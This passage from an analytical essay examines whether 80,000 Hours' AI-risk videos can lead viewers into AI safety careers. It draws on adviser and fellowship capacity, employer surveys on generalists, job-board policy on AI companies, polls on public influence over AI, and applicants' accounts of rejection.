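Employers also told MATS that AI tools were raising the standard for newcomers. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI, while juniors often accept it and leave tangled code that someone must later rewrite. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good judgement about what to research.

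MATS chose the organisations for its interviews, spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research, and reported general impressions instead of counts. It also trains researchers for these organisations, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships are valuable. But its findings agree with the job listings. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which uses a wider range of material but still draws heavily on MATS, reaches a similar view and also reports a shortage of experienced operations staff.

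The theories predict that the 24-year-old machine-learning graduate in the earlier example will respond well to the film, but because of the shortage she would join the longest queue in the field. An experienced research manager of 50 could be far more useful, because they would need little supervision and could supervise others. But 80,000 Hours expects older people to be less willing to change career.

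### If one view in a hundred led to a career search

Suppose that 1 per cent of the film's 8.9 million views each led a different person to start a career search, and that each of these people wanted one call with an 80,000 Hours adviser. If the advisers accepted everyone, spoke to nobody else and continued to hold about 1,400 calls a year, they would need about 64 years to speak to all 89,000 people.

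The 1 per cent figure is only illustrative, so the table shows a range of values. The last column compares the number of searchers with 2,500 fellowship places a year, again assuming that each searcher wants one place and nobody else applies.

| Share of views leading to a search | Searchers | Time to advise them all | Time to give each a fellowship place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89,000 | 64 years | 36 years |
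| 0.1% | 8,900 | 6.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.01% | 890 | 7.6 months | 4.3 months |
| 0.001% | 89 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |

If about one view in 6,400 led to a career search, the film would fill the advisers' calendar for a year. The true share may be higher or lower. A video made solely to produce 17-second emails got one from roughly every 40 views, and a career search is much more demanding, so 1 per cent is surely far too high.

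In 2024, visitors to the 80,000 Hours website spent about 157,000 hours reading, and the organisation received 9,444 applications for advice, or six for every hundred hours. At that rate, the film's 1.4 million hours of viewing would produce about 84,000 applications. But the team valued an hour of viewing at between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour of reading. If applications follow the same ratio, the film would have led to between 280 and 28,000 of them, enough for between ten weeks and twenty years of calls. This range may be too high, because some applicants in 2024 came from podcasts or advertisements rather than from reading the website. The team's ratio was also not a forecast of applications.

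The 64-year estimate changes under other assumptions. On average people watched 29 per cent of the film, and its section on what to do came at the end. If only a fifth of views got that far, and 1 per cent of those led to a search, the advisers would need 13 years. Capacity may also grow. Four advisers planned about 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, and in May 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026) advertised for up to three more. At the same pace, seven advisers would hold about 2,100 calls a year and need 42 years for the original 89,000. The advertisement lists an expected 10 to 12 calls a week for each adviser, almost twice the pace planned for early 2026. At 11 calls a week for 46 weeks a year, seven advisers would need 25 years.

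An AI adviser, such as the one 80,000 Hours now offers, could in principle talk to all 89,000 people. It would not create jobs for them, so they would wait for employers instead of advisers.

### Those who could and those who did

The 142 known placements undercount the people capable of filling such positions. Some capable people never applied, others applied and lost to someone slightly better, and others changed the direction of their work without using any service that 80,000 Hours tracks, as a civil servant might by moving to her ministry's AI team after watching the film.

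Some capable applicants miss out. MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants but the program made only 126 offers, so a third of the people whom mentors considered good enough to rank received no offer. One employer routinely found at least 20 candidates in a hiring round who seemed ready to start. Chance also affects who is selected. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewers at fellowships with thousands of applicants have very little time for each one, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

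Yet the same review found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If capable applicants were plentiful and easy to recognise, these fellowships would be expected to fill their places. The organisers may be setting the standard too high or missing good people, or they may be right that few applicants would benefit. The figures don't show which explanation is correct, because nobody has admitted a random sample of rejected applicants to see how they do.

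The number of jobs also limits how many people can act on the advice, even if each of them is qualified. When 20 good candidates apply for one post, any of them could get it, but 19 will not. It can therefore be true that each viewer of a film might find a job in AI safety, even if the film leads far more of them to look for one than the field can employ. If 1 per cent of the audience had the necessary ability, that would be up to 89,000 people, about eighty times the number who worked in the field by the 2025 count.

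The number of positions grows as people join the field. About 10 per cent of the MATS alumni who took part before 2025 founded AI safety organisations, and some of those organisations now employ others. MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year and has added a track for people who want to start organisations or recruit and train others. A newcomer who founds an organisation or becomes a good research manager may create more positions than they fill, but beginners rarely do either straight away. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of all 2026 fellows did so, 1,600 to 2,000 people would be looking for positions in a field that was counted at 1,100 people the year before. Either the field is growing much faster than that count suggests, some fellows are attending several programmes, or many will have to look elsewhere.

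### Finding a few exceptional people

80,000 Hours can answer that it never expected most viewers to change career. It thinks a small minority of people does most of the good, so a film could be a great success even if almost no viewers changed career. If the AI 2027 film led ten people, or one per 890,000 views, into useful work they would not otherwise have done, it cost $16,000 per person. MATS spends more than that on one fellow's stipend and computing budget over ten weeks.

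There is some evidence that such people exist. The three who credited Robert Miles's videos are examples, if their memories are accurate. In a 2024 survey of people involved in effective altruism, 59 per cent said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. But these are the recollections of people who did join, so they can't be used to estimate how rare such people were in the original audience.

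The best available test is 80,000 Hours' own experience of advertising. From 2023 to mid-2025, it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube creators. Its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people, and its newsletter subscribers doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. On average the results met or exceeded expectations. But after analysing the impact in the second quarter of 2025, the organisation concluded that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it had hoped. It planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million and move money into content that people find for themselves, beginning with video.

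This counts against the idea that reaching enough people is a cost-effective way to find exceptional ones. Audience size and subscriptions both looked good, but the most important result was disappointing. The same could happen with a film, and 80,000 Hours does not yet have the data to tell.

But the finding is weaker evidence against films than it seems. The organisation did not publish the cost of attracting a promising user or the cost it had hoped for, so the shortfall may have been small. An analysis in mid-2025 would also have missed people who saw an advertisement in 2024 and will change career in 2027. The film's viewers may be more interested in the subject than people interrupted by an advertisement, since they chose to watch and stayed for nine minutes on average. The organisation treated the result as a reason to make more video.

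80,000 Hours has since returned to advertising on a larger scale than it planned. According to its job advertisement for a marketer, *Open position* (2026), by May 2026 it had a marketing budget of about $2 million a year, sponsored large channels such as Kurzgesagt and Veritasium, and intended to "scale quickly". It describes the audience it most wants to reach as "niche and unusual", and it wants the marketer to check whether the results that advertising platforms report match what people later do.

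The headhunters' records suggest that there are still good people to find. De Santis reports that about half of the people employers hired after a search had never been in the database of 16,000. Employers probably knew some of them well already, so a film would have added nothing. Others may be people a film could reach, but nobody has published how many of these hires had seen one.

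## What the advice tells people without technical skills

80,000 Hours tells visitors on its home page, "You don't need a technical background to make a big difference." The sentence appears beside an invitation to apply for a call with an adviser, along with endorsements from a research scientist at Anthropic and the research director of an institute for AI law. How useful this advice is to the 50-year-old nurse in the earlier example depends on which jobs the organisation has in mind and whether employers would consider him for them.

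### The paths on offer

The careers hub links to reviews of nine AI-focused paths. Six seem to need little or no technical training: policy, advocacy, grantmaking, fieldbuilding, governance work related to China, and "macrostrategy" (research into the largest questions about how the arrival of advanced AI should go). The hub's "Other top paths" include journalism, operations management, founding organisations, American electoral politics and earning to give. 80,000 Hours warns on its home page that the paths it reviews can be competitive and demanding, and that its services mostly cover careers in the United States and Britain.

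Technical readers get clear standards for judging whether they qualify. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer could apply for some research posts immediately, even without a background in machine learning. Someone who could get into one of the ten best doctoral programmes in machine learning would be on track to lead research. People have a much harder time judging whether they could run an AI safety organisation, particularly if they have only worked in a hospital.

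A more recent 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, is for viewers of a film about OpenAI and starts from their current position. 80,000 Hours asks whether they work at a leading AI company, have political or public influence, or have skills or connections that could affect how people build or use AI. Its examples for the last question include law, finance and education. It argues that professions like these are deciding now how to respond to AI, so members who learn about the risks can have "tremendous influence". The nurse could reasonably answer yes to the last question, because hospitals use AI tools too. Here 80,000 Hours treats him as a professional who already has something to offer, whereas the advice on the page for the March film was to "skill up". A cleaner or a bus driver would struggle to answer yes to any of the three questions, but could still sign up for the newsletter.

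### Todd's plan for changing career

Todd gave a fuller version of this advice in May 2026, in a podcast interview with Qureshi, an 80,000 Hours presenter. Todd said the change ahead is more like the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed than a puzzle for technical researchers, which is how many people think of AI risk. Preventing a small group from seizing power takes people who understand society and geopolitics. Protecting against engineered pandemics mainly takes engineers and people who can build companies. The possibility that AI systems are sentient raises questions for philosophers and lawyers.

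Todd's plan for joining this work has five steps:

1. Learn the basics from eleven essential readings and a BlueDot Impact course.
2. Choose a path: operations and organisation-building, communications and policy, or technical research. Lawyers, historians, economists and engineers may find specialist posts.
3. Talk to people at the organisations you would like to join. Ask how your skills might help, and what you could do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role.
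4. Apply widely, for fellowships as well as jobs.
5. Complete a piece of work that you can show to employers.

Todd said organisations are short of people to manage staff, keep accounts, hire and find offices, and that people from business or "pretty much any other field" might have the skills. Communicators and policy staff are also in strong demand. Todd said newcomers can get into such roles "in just a couple of months", even with no background in AI.

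The course and the finished project give people a chance to succeed early, so in Bandura's terms this plan offers much more than persuasion. The nurse could complete the first three steps in his spare time.

The promise that people can switch within a couple of months has less support. Todd gave no figures for how long people take or how many succeed. In a longer guide, an 80,000 Hours adviser also suggests that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months, and reports that almost everyone she or he had seen succeed had followed steps like these. But this doesn't show how many people followed the steps and failed. The adviser also warns that applicants without relevant experience may first need to spend a year in another job, and recommends visiting or moving to San Francisco, London or Washington. For a nurse with dependants, two or three months may be enough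 to prepare a good application, but probably not to find a job.

### What employers ask for

In 2025, Todd and Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, surveyed leaders of organisations working to make AGI safe. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports the 38 replies. Several leaders said that, outside technical research, applicants could learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship if they were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. One to three years also seemed to be plenty for policy posts. The leaders advised applicants to publish their work, so that employers could see their ability and initiative, and to meet people at events. They struggled most to find people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know about AI, and chiefs of staff (senior aides who help a leader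 run an organisation).

Barnes concluded that people don't need ten years' experience or a niche set of skills to contribute. But the leaders' list of shortages includes Mandarin and a European passport, which nobody can acquire in a few months. Barnes also reports the answers without counts, so "several" could mean four leaders or fifteen. And the person hired may have much more experience than the employer's minimum. The job board listed 287 biosecurity jobs in 2025, according to *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, a collection of EA Forum posts. Of these, 113 were labelled only entry-level or junior, and another 31 junior to mid-career. One reader asked whether the people hired had more experience than those labels imply. Another, who had looked for such work, replied that many of the supposedly junior jobs were also open to senior candidates or required a postgraduate degree.

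By 2026 the field was using the word "generalists" for people who work in operations, management, communications or fieldbuilding rather than technical research. In April that year, Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that generalists had become harder to find than researchers. They had run training programmes for two years and spoken to about 30 senior people in the field. In their experience, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people with the commitment, general competence and knowledge of AI safety that the employer requires.

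The three writers did not name the organisations, so outsiders can't check these numbers. Their post also announced a new training programme for generalists. In a separate study, two people trying to move into generalist roles reached a more cautious conclusion. They approached about twenty organisations, held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response. Most participants worked in fieldbuilding or governance. One, who matches candidates with employers, said about half the posts they filled each year were related to operations. But the leader of a small research organisation had filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral and did not think hiring was a major problem. The interviewers acknowledged that their own job searches inclined them to see a shortage.

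### How a shortage can coexist with hundreds of rejections

An employer that wants a rare combination of qualities can reject nearly all of its 300 applicants and still be short of staff. Suppose one applicant in ten has managed people well and one in ten knows the field. If the two qualities are unrelated, only about three applicants have both.

Some jobs don't need both professional expertise and knowledge of AI safety. Topaz and colleagues distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes or finding talent. Experienced professionals can usually do hard ops without knowing much about AI safety, but in soft ops, knowledge of the field matters more than professional expertise. An accountant may therefore find it easier to enter the field than a project manager, even though the project manager's skills sound more general.

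Several participants in the interview study thought that a competent professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no experience of AI safety to deal with outside institutions, who soon made it much more effective. Other employers were less willing to take that risk. Some put commitment to the mission first and others professional competence, so an application that impressed one employer might be rejected by another. Most used a sample task to assess candidates for operations posts, which should help outsiders with unfamiliar CVs. The participant with the most hiring experience preferred people who had worked in non-profits, so an administrator at a charitable hospital might be a stronger candidate than she realises.

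The difficulty is getting far enough to take the test. Nearly all the participants said they found people mainly through personal connections. Barnes estimates that more than 80 per cent of senior hires in the effective altruism movement are made without advertising the job publicly. Public job boards are therefore least useful to the experienced people employers most want.

Barnes also explained the contrast in a reply to an applicant on the EA Forum. Many people with excellent credentials lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a role requires, and an organisation working on a neglected problem may have too few managers to take on more staff. One reader compared this to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos across the city and runs out after fifty customers. The applicant disputed the point about credentials, arguing that an employer with 300 good applicants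 will choose whoever needs the least supervision, so high requirements may be a sign that good applicants are plentiful.

Both could be right about different people. Participants in the interview study described plenty of motivated juniors and a shortage of experienced professionals. If that is typical, "the field needs operations people" accurately describes employers' needs but is misleading encouragement for someone starting a career.

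### Training designed for researchers

Junior people have few ways to become the experienced generalists employers want. Topaz and colleagues count about twenty fellowships for research and only seven for other kinds of work. They expect those seven to have around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with at least 2,000 in research. The seven non-research programmes prepare people for journalism, policy, communications, founding organisations or running university groups, but none is specifically for operations managers.

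In a 2025 forum essay, a former fellow of a selective programme for school-leavers argues that this imbalance distorts the whole field. Newcomers mostly see research fellowships and assume research is the way in, even if they would be better at something else. Some of those who succeed later move into management or advocacy, where they use their second-best skills. Employers also treat a research fellowship as evidence of commitment, which puts experienced managers from other industries at a disadvantage.

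One person who had done a lot of hiring disagreed. If the only choice were between a researcher who had become a manager and someone with a business degree who had managed people at a technology company, this person would choose the researcher. Researchers can learn to manage on the job, but managers rarely learn enough technical material to decide which research deserves priority. This is a good reason to prefer researchers for jobs that involve such decisions, but not for payroll, events or press work. One participant in the interview study said that when people from research were given operations work, others had to correct it.

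Topaz and colleagues announced the Generator Residency, which was to train 15 to 30 generalists for three months from June 2026. By November it had led to at least two further programmes, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Neither suits the nurse, because one is a fellowship for senior security professionals and the other prepares technical people for policy work.

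Beginners can also gain experience outside AI. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), 80,000 Hours announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It would keep listing junior ones, partly because people could build skills in them and use those skills on AI later. In response to the objection that AI doesn't suit everyone, 80,000 Hours said that a person's fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, since all causes need operations, strategy and communications. That fairly describes the daily work, but a good charity administrator who applies to an AI safety organisation may still lose the job to someone who knows the field.

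### Jobs at AI companies

The job board also lists jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI. After 80,000 Hours released its AI 2027 film, one critic followed the links and found that three of the first five jobs were at these companies. An article about whether to work there was much harder to find. Another critic, Geoffrey Miller, called the companies "arguably the most dangerous organizations in human history". He sees no reason to believe anyone can keep superintelligent AI aligned with human values. If nobody can, safety research at these companies only gives the public a false sense of security.

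Barnes replied that the board's policy is to exclude capabilities roles (work on making AI more powerful) at the leading companies. The board aims to list jobs that contribute meaningfully to safety, and Barnes asked Miller to identify any that did not. It would not list a harmful job just because a well-meaning person might do less damage in it than someone else.

The job board once had a looser policy. In February 2024, an 80,000 Hours writer argued that working at an AI company, "even in non-safety roles", could be the best career step for some readers, and gave this as the main reason for listing such jobs. Later that year, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI and its rules against former staff criticizing it had become public, the board limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. By then, Barnes no longer trusted OpenAI to prioritize preventing an existential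 catastrophe, but thought that even a reckless company should keep its models from being stolen.

Critics answered that a company can call almost any research "alignment", and that readers will take a listing as an endorsement whatever the disclaimer says. 80,000 Hours reworded its disclaimers in response. The main disagreement is about how much a safety employee can achieve inside a company whose overall direction is dangerous. A person's view on that determines whether they should want more cautious people in these jobs or none.

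80,000 Hours' own advice to people without technical skills is close to the critics'. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024) says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up the development of dangerous AI. It recommends avoiding roles in marketing, communications, human resources, sales and operations unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. These are many of the jobs that a non-technical person could do. The article makes exceptions for some roles, such as governance research or an operations post that helps a safety team. It also rejects the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, because the person a company chooses will probably do it better than the next candidate.

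The dispute matters for response efficacy because viewers hear in a film that AI companies may kill everyone, then find links below it to jobs at those companies. Some viewers may decide that safety staff can do the most good there, while others may conclude that the advice is self-defeating. In the invented ratings used earlier, the machine-learning graduate gave a career change 6 out of 7 for response efficacy. If the listings reduced that to 3, her discriminating value would fall from +1 to −2, and Witte's model would no longer predict that she would act, even though her confidence in her own abilities had not changed.

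Trust in 80,000 Hours may matter too. The organisation discloses in the same review that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Williams wrote in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (November 2026) that the movement had "grown too close to AI companies". A viewer who agrees may discount the advice even when it recommends a job in government or at an independent non-profit.

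### What a non-technical reader might conclude

Advice pages and vacancies show what organisations say and what jobs they offer, but they can't show what readers conclude. The same material supports several conclusions.

The most obvious message is that AI safety has a place for people like the reader. 80,000 Hours plainly intends this, and Todd's remarks about business experience and a couple of months make it more specific. The evidence from employers supports a weaker version, that there are places for some non-technical people, mostly experienced ones who also know the field or have a specialism such as finance. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a notice for an online event, describes generalists as the field's biggest shortage but adds that "the bar is high" and that the way in is largely informal. It is unknown whether readers notice the qualification or remember only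 the invitation.

A reader could also decide that the problem is for experts to solve, although nobody at 80,000 Hours says so and Todd argues the opposite. The people who endorse the advisers on the home page hold research posts, the organisation selects applicants for advice partly on their ability to excel, and the vacancies require knowledge that few outsiders have. Bandura's work on learning from others suggests that such examples would do little to raise the nurse's confidence, but this is a theoretical prediction that no survey of the site's readers has tested.

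The organisation's wider advice contradicts the remaining possibility, that only a full-time job counts. Todd recommends that people who stay in their jobs donate, spread ideas and build political support, and Wiblin tells those who can't switch that they are not powerless. But the three options on the page for the March film all lead towards employment. A viewer who read only that page would have good reason to think that 80,000 Hours wanted them to take a job in AI safety.

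## What audiences and applicants report

80,000 Hours lacks good data on its own viewers. However, opinion polls give some idea of how much influence people feel they have over AI in general, and a few viewers and applicants have described what happened when they tried to help.

### How much say people feel they have

Most Americans report having little influence over AI. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a report for the non-partisan Pew Research Center, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked people how much control they had over AI in their own lives. Pew's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) covers a narrower question about doctors and hospitals. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) includes the question closest to the subject of the films, which is how far people "have a say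 in how artificial intelligence is developed and regulated" by companies and the government.

| Poll | Dates and sample | What people rated | Little or none | Some | A lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | 9–15 June 2025, 5,023 US adults | Control over whether AI is used in their lives | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Verasight | 13–18 May 2026, 1,000 US adults | Say in the development and regulation of AI | 78% | 14% | 7% |
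| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026, US adults | Say in whether a healthcare provider uses AI in their care | 53% | 16% | 17% |

In the Verasight poll, 49 per cent chose the lowest answer, "not at all". In the two Pew surveys, 61 per cent wanted more influence in their lives generally and 63 per cent wanted more in their healthcare.

A poll of 1,002 registered voters on 12–15 June 2026 seems to contradict these results. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 79 per cent thought that they controlled technology and 20 per cent that technology controlled them. But people can control how they use ChatGPT and still have no say in what OpenAI builds next. Control over personal use would not protect anyone from extinction, so the Verasight result is more relevant here.

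*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Someone with these doubts may expect a letter to a politician to achieve little, even if it is easy to write.

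Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Witte's model predicts avoidance or denial when people are highly concerned but feel they have little influence. But respondents may have been thinking of their jobs or privacy, and concern about those is very different from fear of extinction.

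People outside the United States also feel they have no influence. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents saw AI as something that happens to them. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about AI and employment rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A request to change career would fit that way of thinking, but the films ask people to protect everyone, and these participants wanted to protect their own livelihoods.

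Trippenbach and colleagues also asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst, though among people aged 18 to 24 existential risk ranked fourth of six themes. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could lead many people to act.

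None of these polls shows how many people would be willing or able to change career to work on AI. They indicate that many people probably felt powerless before they were asked to change career, so a viewer who feels powerless after a film may not have got that feeling from the film.

### Three viewers of the AI 2027 film

When 80,000 Hours announced its AI 2027 film on the EA Forum in July 2025, one commenter liked it but reported some dread, "such as 'oh gosh, there's nothing I can do'". The commenter compared the film to climate activists' warnings that everyone will die by 2030, which frighten people without offering useful steps, and asked that later videos include concrete actions for reducing the risk.

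This commenter noticed the film's career request and the 80,000 Hours resources at the end, but suggested the resources might not help because YouTube's audience is young and many college students will graduate after 2027. A student who believes the film's timetable has no time to follow its advice. An action that a student could take this month might solve that problem, but more vacancies or a more encouraging tone would not.

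The commenter felt dread and still asked for practical information, which fits awkwardly with Witte's choice between danger control and fear control.

Another commenter had avoided material about AI 2027 to protect their mental health. They found the film very approachable, said Floyd's manner and the video's style made the dark content bearable, and looked forward to more. A good presenter may therefore keep some anxious people watching long enough to hear what they can do.

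Both commenters posted on a forum for effective altruists, where many readers have known 80,000 Hours for years. Their comments are examples of how people can react, but they aren't evidence of how common either reaction is among millions of YouTube viewers. Someone who felt hopeless and closed the tab would be unlikely to discuss it on the forum.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, the third viewer, Marais (2026), recalls working as a freelance web designer and worrying about AI's effect on the profession when YouTube recommended the film in late 2025. The existential risks gripped Marais immediately. Further reading led to an introductory course on effective altruism, and by the end of it Marais had decided to move into AI safety.

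### Six months of trying

Marais began by volunteering for two organisations. For AISafety.com, which lists resources for people entering the field, Marais did user research and redesigned the events page. For IAIGA.org, Marais rebranded and rebuilt the whole website and set up a database for managing signatures. Advisers at two careers services, Probably Good and AI Safety Quest, confirmed that the field needed these skills, though Marais seldom saw that need reflected on job boards. They recommended continuing the volunteer projects and taking a course.

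By June 2026 Marais had nearly finished both projects, completed a short BlueDot course, applied for a longer one, attended a conference in London and redesigned a portfolio. Paid commercial work had become something like a side project. Marais had promising leads but no contracted work in AI safety. Marais remained very hopeful, but concluded that starting out in the field "requires an excessive amount of effort" and that few people would get so far. Freelancers, unlike most employees, are used to finding their way without instructions.

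This account contains most of what theory recommends for building confidence. Marais completed real projects, and experienced people repeatedly said that the skills were useful. But the six months produced no evidence that anyone would pay for those skills. A person in this position can become more confident of doing good work while doubting more that it will provide a living.

Marais also heard rumours of exploitation. People who are worried about AI want to work on it, they have to work for free before anyone will pay them, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. Marais doesn't object to any of these separately, but thinks together they let organisations take advantage of people.

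Readers who replied to Marais disagreed about what the difficulty of entering the field means. One, who works in communications and has no technical skills, thought people should stop calling generalists a bottleneck. This reader argued that if demand were so high, newcomers would not need months of unpaid work to get a job, and said the field sounded more like publishing, which is known to be hard to enter. At the very least, the reader wanted people to specify "highly skilled generalists".

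Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, liked the idea but could not find wording that worked. Advertising for a "highly skilled generalist", or for anyone who can do a certain task, mostly tests readers' confidence. Asking for people who have already done the task excludes capable newcomers. Referrals from trusted contacts avoid these problems but limit West to a familiar circle. Self-efficacy therefore affects who applies as well as how applicants feel afterwards. The same advertisement may put off a modest hospital manager and attract an overconfident graduate.

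### Experienced professionals at the door

A study published in 2026 collected more accounts of this kind through interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to join the field and seven organisation leaders and talent specialists. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, some for more than 30, in areas including government, law, healthcare, education and technology. Most came forward through contacts from an earlier article on hiring. Thirteen people described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had ever made.

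Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships, conferences and mentoring. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Another built tools for evaluating AI on nights and weekends without pay.

One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included several interviews with leaders, a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total, more than this person would expect for a higher post in another industry. Another candidate reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found the interviewer did not know about the earlier work. Application forms described as taking half an hour contained several essay questions. In-person trials lasting several days were difficult for candidates who needed a visa or could not leave their current job.

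The interviewers estimated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, unsuccessful applicants account for 1,996 of the 2,000 hours. Even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the applications with almost no human effort, the other 50 applicants would together lose about 200 hours.

Employers have reasons for caution besides the harm a bad hire can do. Recruiters reported CVs that matched the vacancy too perfectly to be genuine, and some applicants could not discuss their listed experience on a call. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Long tests can therefore help the outsiders who complain about them. But seven of the professionals thought that employers, especially those who believe very little time remains to make AI safe, gave too little weight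 to the harm of leaving a post empty.

Nine applicants also said they did not know which signs of suitability mattered to employers. On the employers' side, five interviewees described questions about values that rewarded familiarity with the community, such as attending its events, joining its programmes and knowing its vocabulary. Three organisations admitted they found outside qualifications hard to interpret. One applicant with ten years' experience in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what. Another tried presenting the same career in different ways, depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence.

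A public health specialist with more than twenty years' experience described a similar problem in reply to the study. Several people had told the specialist that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. But public health staff often must design responses to new problems quickly and with poor information, which sounds like good preparation for work on AI. The nurse in the earlier example might face the same assumption about people who have spent their careers in hospitals.

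### What the rejection letters contain

Seven interviewees in the study saw better feedback as one of the field's greatest opportunities. Many candidates could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had described themselves badly or had applied at the wrong time.

In 2026, another applicant collected rejection letters from about twenty organisations, adding more in September, and used Claude to look for common features. Most of the letters came from fellowships and courses. Almost every letter invited the applicant to try again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact, many mentioned 80,000 Hours, and another common suggestion was to publish some work. A few organisations sent only a few sentences with almost no advice.

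Rejected applicants can be referred back to resources they have already used. A viewer might go from a film to the 80,000 Hours careers pages, take a BlueDot course, apply for a fellowship, and receive a rejection letter recommending BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. The collection also includes rejection letters from both organisations. The collector noted that applicants who have finished every BlueDot course can feel "stuck at the starting gate" when they get this advice again.

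Some organisations handle rejection much better. ML4Good, which runs introductory training, has seven versions of its rejection letter. It invites overqualified applicants to teach, puts near misses on a waiting list and directs people who chose the wrong subject to a more suitable one. MATS gave an applicant who had reached its third stage long feedback on their work test, much of it generated by a language model. The Horizon Career Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington and offers them $400 towards having future applications reviewed.

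Detailed letters take staff time, and one reader with recruitment experience pointed out that individual comments can expose an employer to discrimination claims. This reader suggested describing what strong and weak candidates had done in each exercise, so that applicants could work out where they fell short.

### What rejection may do to confidence

Whether repeated rejection should lower an applicant's self-efficacy, as Bandura's account of early failure predicts it will, depends on how much each rejection reveals about the applicant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant sees an even chance of being a strong candidate, and that a fellowship accepts 10 per cent of strong candidates and 1 per cent of weak ones. After one rejection, the chance of being strong is

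(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

A single rejection should therefore barely change the applicant's mind. Ten rejections from similar programmes would reduce the figure to about 28 per cent, if each decision depended only on the candidate's strength and luck. Giving up after the first rejection is probably an overreaction, though it may also be a mistake to ignore ten.

Suppose the fellowship's rejection letters also told 20 per cent of strong candidates and 2 per cent of weak ones that they came close. An applicant who receives this message has a 91 per cent chance of being strong, and should be more confident after the rejection than before it. Those who receive the ordinary letter should lower their estimate to 42 per cent instead of 48. Honest feedback therefore encourages some applicants and discourages others, while "please apply again" gives no information if everyone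 receives it.

Neither the study nor the collection of letters measured how rejection changes applicants' confidence, but the applicants' accounts suggest that experience makes a difference. A lawyer with twenty years of successful practice has good grounds for blaming the process, while a recent graduate has little besides the rejection to judge their ability by. One interviewee spoke of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand", which expresses more doubt about getting in than about being able to do the work.

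Seven of the 18 professionals came to feel that they could not keep investing in the change. Their reasons included money and not knowing whether further effort was worthwhile. Former participants in training programmes reported that colleagues with long experience in technology and finance had concluded that they could not enter the field and had gone elsewhere. Leaders of organisations that prepare people for the field advised some applicants to consider other directions. That advice may have been kind and accurate, but it is very different from a film's invitation to find a place in the field.

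### People who found a way in or around

Other applicants succeeded, including three professionals in the study who had obtained career-change grants or paid fellowships. One reader who replied to Marais, a communications specialist with more than twenty years' experience, had already worked for AI safety organisations. The competition didn't trouble this reader, who reasoned that if better-qualified people were getting the jobs, the future of AI was in good hands. The remark was partly a joke, but it resembles the reaction of a viewer who is content to leave the problem to experts.

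Five of the professionals turned to their own projects after months of job applications, and three more were considering it. Some registered organisations or started consultancies. Others found they could contribute once they stopped applying and spent the time on independent projects and conversations. One interviewee worried that this would produce many small, disconnected efforts when promising existing projects needed help to grow, but also thought that trying many things at once might be sensible when nobody knows what will work.

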